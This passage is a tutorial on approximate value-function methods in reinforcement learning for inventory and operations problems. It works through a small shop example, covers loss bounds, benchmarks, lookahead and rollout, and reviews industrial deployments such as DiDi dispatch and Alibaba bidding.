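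A decision took between 0.04 and 0.18 seconds, compared with at most 0.01 for PPO. This is fast enough for daily orders, but Q-learning would also need the solver during training, because every target contains a maximum. A long DQN run with 12.5 million updates on 32 transitions each would need 400 million solutions, which would take about 230 days if computed one after another at 0.05 seconds each. *Reinforcement learning with combinatorial actions for coupled restless bandits* (2025) nevertheless combines a deep Q-network with an integer programme, for problems where the decision is a long list of yes-or-no choices.

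Post-decision values would reduce the work, because the network's output would already be averaged over demand and the owner would need only one copy of the network. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for the Dynamic Inventory Routing Problem* (2025) learns such values for deliveries to several locations and uses a solver to handle the constraints.

*Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026) reports that integer programmes still become too slow when decisions have very many components. It instead uses a network to propose an order, a small calculation to move the proposal to the nearest feasible order, and a rounding step. Training adjusts the network by following each order's effect through the simulated days, which requires a model where costs and stock respond smoothly to the order almost everywhere. The shop's delivery charge would be difficult for a plain version of this method because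 it is the same for one unit as for forty, so it gives no signal about how much to order.

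## Testing whether the resulting policy is good enough

Whichever method fits the value model, the owner of the twenty-product shop gets a greedy policy but can't look up the right orders to check it against. If she knows how far her values are from the true ones, she can calculate the most that the policy can lose compared with the best policy. She usually doesn't know this, so she also needs tests that work without the true values.

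### How much a greedy policy can lose

Singh and Yee (1994) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that if every estimated action value is within ε of the true one, the greedy policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from any starting state. Let L be the policy's largest loss. In the state where it occurs, let a be the optimal action and b the action the greedy policy takes.

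1. The greedy policy prefers b, so the estimate for b is at least as high as the estimate for a.
2. Each estimate is off by at most ε, so the true value of b is at most 2ε below that of a.
3. Taking b today and acting optimally afterwards therefore loses at most 2ε.
4. The policy doesn't act optimally afterwards, but from tomorrow on it loses at most L, which counts as γL today.
5. So L is at most 2ε + γL, and therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

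In the one-product shop, the least-squares line differs from the true shelf values by up to 0.47. The cost of an order is known exactly, so the action values are off by the same amount, and the bound on the policy's loss is 2 × 0.47/0.2 = 4.67. The policy based on this line always fills the shelf. Its values are (10, 11, 13), while the optimal values are (10.33, 11.5, 13.33), so its largest actual loss is 0.5.

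The bound is so much higher because it assumes the largest possible loss every day. The line undervalues one unit by 0.47 and overvalues two by 0.23, so choosing wrongly between them could lose up to 0.70. Ordering at stock 1 loses only 0.17, and under this policy the shopkeeper has one unit on just half of the mornings. Starting from stock 1, she loses 0.17 today and another 0.33 over later days. In general, a policy's loss is the discounted sum of the losses from its decisions, averaged over the states it visits.

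In some problems, the loss equals the bound. Suppose a machine earns 10 a day on setting A and 9 on setting B, and the setting affects nothing else. At γ = 0.8, the true action values are 50 and 49. If both estimates are 49.5, each is off by 0.5, and an operator who always breaks the tie by choosing B loses 1 every day. The discounted losses add up to 5, which is 2 × 0.5/0.2.

An operator who knew the daily earnings would never make this mistake, because both settings lead to the same state and A comes out ahead whatever value is estimated for that state. Singh and Yee's bound is smaller, 2γε/(1 − γ), for policies that use exact rewards and transition probabilities and estimate only the values of next states. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same bound for objectives that account for risk instead of using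 a plain average. If the decisions come from a solver that stops within some tolerance of the best one, the bound increases by that tolerance divided by 1 − γ, according to the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss*.

The owner can't compute these bounds without the true values. She can instead measure δ, the most that one exact Bellman update changes any of her estimates, and use the fact that ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). For the least-squares line, δ is 0.62, so ε is at most 3.1 and the loss is at most 31. This bound is useless here because no state is worth more than 20.

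Repeated fitting has a similar problem. If each round of approximate value iteration adds an error of up to ε, the loss can reach 2γε/(1 − γ)², which is 40ε at γ = 0.8 and 19,800ε at γ = 0.99. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2012) shows that the loss is this large for some problems, and that a policy that changes over time can have a much better guarantee than one that always applies the same rule.

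Singh and Yee add that a policy with a small loss can still fail. Suppose the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal 50 steps away. At γ = 0.8, that reward is worth about 0.00001 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal has almost no loss.

### When loss shrinks faster than error

In the shop, the closest decision is at stock 1, where waiting is better by 0.17. If every estimated action value is within 0.08 of the truth, the policy makes the best choice at every stock level and the loss is zero, even though the bound allows a loss of up to 0.8. Any problem with a short list of decisions has an error threshold below which the policy is optimal, but that threshold may be very small.

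With continuous decisions there is no threshold, but the loss can shrink with the square of the error. Suppose a shop's daily profit at price p is 10 − (p − 5)². Charging 5.2 instead of the best price, 5, loses 0.04, and charging 5.1 loses 0.01. Halving the error in the price cuts the loss to a quarter because profit is flat near its peak.

*Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning* (Duan and Wainwright, 2024) shows when this carries over to long sequences of decisions. A small error in the next stage's values must cause only a proportionally small error in the current stage's, and a slightly different decision must lead to only slightly different future states. The estimates must also start near the true values, and the value model must be able to represent the Bellman update of any estimate. For a problem with H stages, the loss is then at most a constant times H³ε², where ε limits how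 much one Bellman update changes the estimates.

The square also reduces the data needed. Under ordinary guarantees, reaching a loss of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 samples, but under these conditions it takes on the order of 100. Duan and Wainwright checked the rate by running fitted Q-iteration with linear features on a standard test problem, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They used between 36,000 and 442,000 recorded transitions, and the loss fell in proportion to one over the number of transitions, as the theory predicts.

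*Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the squared error in fitted Q-iteration with a logarithmic loss. It proves bounds on the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy, and these bounds shrink as the cost of the best possible policy falls. Where a good policy reliably reaches the goal at no cost, the logarithmic loss needs fewer samples than the squared error.

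### Four checks

The most informative check is to solve a smaller version of the problem exactly. The owner of the twenty-product shop can compute the optimal policy for two products, then run her procedure on those two products with the same kinds of features and the same training. If the resulting policy is poor, she has found a fault that adding products is unlikely to fix. A good result is weaker evidence, because the small version may lack whatever makes the large one hard. The one-product shop, for instance, has no shared delivery charge.

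Next, she should set the value of the future to zero and see how much worse the policy becomes. In the one-product shop, the shopkeeper would then compare orders by the day's expected profit alone. With an empty shelf, ordering one unit or two gives an expected profit of 1, so she is indifferent. But an empty shop is worth 7 if she orders one and the full 10.33 if she orders two. In this shop, the value function affects the policy only by breaking that tie. If zeroing a value model hardly changes the results, either the future doesn't matter much or the model isn't capturing it.

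The third comparison is with a simple rule, tuned as carefully as the value model. In the one-product shop, the best refill rule is to fill up to 2 units when the shelf is empty. This rule is optimal and beats the policy from the least-squares line. Both policies should be tested on the same simulated customers, and the rule's levels should come from a search in the same simulator.

Finally, she should plot the predicted values against the totals that the policy earns in simulation. If the points scatter or bend, features are missing. If the points from one group of states lie far from the rest, the training data probably contained few of those states.

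This plot can look fine even when the policy is wrong. With the least-squares line, the predictions for a morning stock of 0, 1 and 2 are 10.57, 11.57 and 13.57, and the simulated totals are 10, 11 and 13. Every prediction is too high by 0.57, and a constant error doesn't change any decision. She will find the mistake at stock 1 only if she also tries the alternative. If she waits once and then goes back to filling the shelf, she earns 11.2 on average instead of 11.

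That difference is small compared with the noise. When both choices are simulated with the same customers, the difference reaches twice its standard error after about 170 pairs of runs. With separate customers, this takes about 2,000 pairs.

Without a simulator, she has to judge policies from old records, which is much harder. Rawat tested this kind of evaluation in a simulated market where a firm offers discounts and customers come to expect them. He had an estimator rank six pricing policies using 500 recorded runs. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings was −0.04 when the records came from random discounts and 0.70 when they came from a mixture of seven past pricing policies.

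The best policy never offered a discount, so most of its customers expected none. The records of random decisions contained every discount but almost no such customers, so they covered all the actions but not all the states.

### The energy storage benchmarks

Scott, Powell and Moazeni (2014), in *Least Squares Policy Iteration with Instrumental Variables vs. Direct Policy Search*, applied the first check to 20 battery problems. In 16 of them, the battery works alongside a wind farm and the grid to meet a fixed demand. In the other four, it only buys and sells power. The policy makes a decision every 15 minutes. They set γ to 0.999 because the policies stored hardly any energy when it was 0.99 or below. The problems have up to 63,360 states, and each took about two weeks of computing to solve exactly, mainly because γ is so close to 1.

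One study compared three ways of choosing the weights of a linear value model with quadratic features. The first two are versions of least-squares policy iteration, a form of approximate policy iteration that fits each policy's values by regression. Each fit used 5,000 randomly drawn states, and there were 30 rounds of fitting.

The plain version minimises the gap between the two sides of Bellman's equation, as Baird's remedy for divergence does. The simulation provides only one random next state for each sample, so the explanatory variables are noisy and the weights stay biased even with unlimited data. The corrected version multiplies each equation by the features of the current state, which are unrelated to that noise. Scott and colleagues prove that this version, which is again the least-squares temporal-difference method, gives the same weights as solving the projected Bellman equation.

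The third approach, direct policy search, does not use Bellman's equation. It treats the weights as settings of a decision rule, simulates the rule with different weights, and keeps the weights that perform best. It chooses the next weights to try using a statistical model of the earlier results. The search was limited to 50 simulated policies.

The corrected regression did much better than the plain one, but reached only 60% to 80% of the optimal value. Direct search averaged 91.8%, and on the 16 wind problems it always reached at least 70%. Since all three methods used the same type of policy, the regression's shortfall came mostly from how it chose the weights. Scott and colleagues suspect the randomly drawn training states, though they were surprised that these caused such large errors, because a quadratic fits the true values well.

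The same thing happens in the one-product shop. When a line approximates the value function, only its slope affects the orders. With a slope below 1.5, the shopkeeper never orders, and an empty shop is worth nothing. An empty shop is worth 10.33 with a slope between 1.5 and 2, and 10 with a slope above 2. Trying a few slopes in a simulator finds the optimal policy, while least squares gives a slope of 2.53, whose policy is worth only 10.

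However, direct search doesn't scale well. Trying five candidates for each of the 40 marginal values in the twenty-product shop would mean testing 9 × 10²⁷ combinations. Scott and colleagues therefore suggest using regression to find roughly the right weights and then improving them by direct search.

Powell's backward method with a table came close to the optimum on another storage problem, so these benchmarks don't show that fitted values work badly on storage problems in general.

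### Looking several steps ahead

A policy can also compensate for a poor value model by planning further ahead before using it. Multistep lookahead works like predictive control, except that the shopkeeper plans the next few days with the real probabilities instead of a forecast. The value model then estimates the value of everything after those days.

If she uses the least-squares line only for tomorrow's shelf, and works out today's sales and tomorrow's order exactly, the values for today's shelf become 8.45, 11.65 and 13.45. The second unit is now worth 1.8, less than the 2 it costs to order at stock 1, so she waits, which makes her policy optimal. The same step corrects the worst model from repeated fitting, (13.6, 16.8, 20). If she has no value model, planning three days ahead is enough.

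In the worst case, each extra day of planning multiplies the value error by γ, so at γ = 0.99 it would take 69 days to halve the error. The improvement in the shop is much larger because most of the error left after an exact update is the same for every shelf.

In *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2024) gives the more general explanation that greedy decisions amount to one step of Newton's method for solving Bellman's equation. Newton's method replaces the curve in an equation with its tangent line at the current guess and solves the simpler equation.

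His example has a state x and a control u. The simplest version costs x² + u² per step and moves the state to x + u, and the aim is to minimise the total cost without discounting. The cost of the best policy is Kx² for some number K, and Bellman's equation reduces to

K = 1 + K/(1 + K)

which has the solution 1.618. Every fixed rule of the form u = Lx has its own version of the right-hand side, which is a straight line in K:

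1 + L² + (1 + L)²K

The curve is the lower edge of all these lines. The greedy rule for an estimate of K is the one whose line is tangent to the curve at that estimate. The rule's true cost is the K at which its line equals K, which is exactly the result of a Newton step from that estimate.

| Estimate of K | Error of the estimate | True cost of the greedy rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.667 | 0.049 |
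| 2 | 0.38 | 1.625 | 0.007 |
| 1.7 | 0.08 | 1.6184 | 0.0004 |
| 0 | 1.62 | infinite | infinite |

Close to the solution, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. The last row shows that a Newton step can fail from a bad starting point. If the estimated future cost is 0, the greedy rule never controls the system, and the total cost grows without bound. One extra step of lookahead raises the estimate from 0 to 1 and reduces the loss to 0.049. Bertsekas shows that longer lookahead widens the range of estimates that lead to a good policy. With finitely many states and decisions and a discount factor below 1, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy whatever the value model.

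The computation needed for planning grows quickly with the number of days planned. Each extra day in the twenty-product shop means considering 3.5 billion possible demands and choosing a new order for each. Planners often replace random demand with a forecast, but Bertsekas warns that they should keep the first step random, because otherwise the calculation is no longer a Newton step.

Rollout is a way to look ahead with less computation. It needs a base policy, which can be any reasonable rule. For each candidate decision, the shopkeeper simulates making that decision and then following the base policy for many days, and she picks the decision with the best average result. She did this when she tried waiting once at stock 1 and then filling the shelf every morning, which was her base policy.

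Rollout performs one round of policy iteration. Its candidates always include the base policy's own decision, so with accurate averages it never does worse than the base policy. With twenty products, the owner can't simulate all 3.5 billion orders, but a solver could propose ten for her to simulate.

Bertsekas's main evidence comes from games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, trains a network that can choose moves instantly, but it plays far better by searching many moves ahead and using the network to judge the positions it reaches. The 1996 version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, improved greatly when it added rollouts. Both programs have the exact rules of their game, while few businesses have an equally exact model of their operations.

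When the model is learned from data, a longer plan relies less on the value estimates but more on the model. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a loss bound that includes both value error and model error, with the model error multiplied by the range of possible values. Rawat cites work showing that small prediction errors can grow at every step of a plan. For linear value models, *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calculates the amount of lookahead and rollout needed, which depends on the features.

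### Other kinds of policy

A value function is only one way to account for the future. Operations researchers commonly use three others.

| Kind of policy | In the shop | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned rule | Fill up to 2 units when the stock reaches 0 | The form of a good policy is known and has few settings |
| Modified cost function | Maximise today's profit plus a bonus for each unit on the shelf | A solver already handles today's decision well and needs a small correction |
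| Lookahead | Plan several days with a forecast, then replan | Good forecasts exist and there is time to compute |
| Value function | Maximise today's profit plus the estimated value of the shelf | Decisions have lasting effects that can be summed over many similar resources |

A modified cost function and a value function can lead to the same calculation. For example, a bonus of 1.8 per unit gives the same orders as a linear value function with slope 1.8. The owner tunes a bonus by simulating the resulting policy, but she fits a value function to Bellman's equation. In this sense, the direct search on the battery problems tuned a modified cost function.

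When theory gives the form of the best policy, a tuned rule of that form is hard to beat. In 2026, Rawat simulated a retailer and its supplier. Clark and Scarf proved in 1960 that the optimal policy for this problem is to order up to fixed levels of total stock. Each method had 500 periods to learn, and Rawat repeated the experiment 20 times.

| Method | Cost per period at the end | Extra cost while learning |
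|---|---|---|
| Optimal levels | 6.6 | 0 |
| Learned model, used to choose the levels | 8.0 | 3,879 |
| Each firm fills up to its own level | 9.8 | 1,965 |
| Order the average demand | 106 | 29,485 |
| Deep Q-network | 211 | 44,137 |

The Q-network did worse than every rule, but 500 periods is very little data for a neural network. The learned model also had a large advantage because it searched only among policies of the right form. The simplest sensible rule had the lowest cost during the 500 periods because it had almost nothing to learn.

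Some problems can be solved without a value function because decisions don't affect the random events. A shop's orders don't change how many customers come, so an owner who has counted every customer can test any ordering rule on last year's demand. Rawat suggests that in such problems supervised learning, which trains directly on past outcomes, can match more elaborate methods with far less engineering. Once prices or advertising influence demand, testing rules on past demand is no longer valid.

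### What happens in practice

In *Value function approximations (VFAs)*, Powell, who spent decades building such systems, calls policies based on Bellman's equation "one of the least used in practice". He considers them powerful for a small number of specialised problems and reports successful implementations at a major railroad and throughout the truckload trucking industry.

Rawat's survey of field applications in 2026 also found few, and fewer still with adequate documentation. Several of them do use learned values:

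| Use | Role of the learned values | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride dispatch at DiDi | The value of each location affects which driver gets which trip | Two weeks in five cities, alternating every three hours | Driver income up 1.3% |
| Search advertising at Alibaba | A deep Q-network sets one bidding parameter per advertiser each hour | 1,000 competing advertisers, against the existing bidding method | Purchases per unit of cost up 13% |
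| Room sales at a Chinese hotel chain | A table picks the average discount, and a linear programme allocates rooms | Five hotels against a weighted mix of others | Revenue per available room up 11.8% |
| Cooling of two buildings | Networks predict the energy use of possible settings | Alternating days for about three months | Energy use down 9% and 13% |

DiDi's system resembles the dispatch models of operations research. Every two seconds, it solves an assignment problem between waiting passengers and free drivers. Each pairing's score combines the fare, the difference in value between the trip's destination and the driver's current location, and a penalty for distance, weighted by the chance that nobody cancels. Temporal-difference updates revise the location values every ten seconds. An earlier version estimated these values with a neural network, but DiDi returned to a table because looking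 them up there takes less computation.

The learner controls only a small part of each system, and established software handles much of the rest. The hotel and cooling systems also avoid bootstrapping by learning from totals over whole paths. YouTube's recommendation team, which had to choose among millions of videos, rejected Q-learning as unstable without testing it.

The size of the reported gains needs careful interpretation. At DiDi, income rose by 2.0% and 1.3% in the two largest cities tested but fell by 0.7% in one of the smaller ones. Alibaba's inventory system, DeepStock, trains a network with a built-in order-up-to form to choose orders directly. In a 2024 pilot on a favourable selection of products, it cut the time goods spend in stock by 9.5 days. When the company extended it to all its products in 2025, the cut was one to two days, with no increase in empty shelves. That is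 still a real saving across more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

Most of these reports come from the teams that built the systems. Powell thinks the only real test is whether other teams choose a method over its competitors and use it under real conditions. His own trucking and railroad examples don't meet that test either, because he reports them himself.
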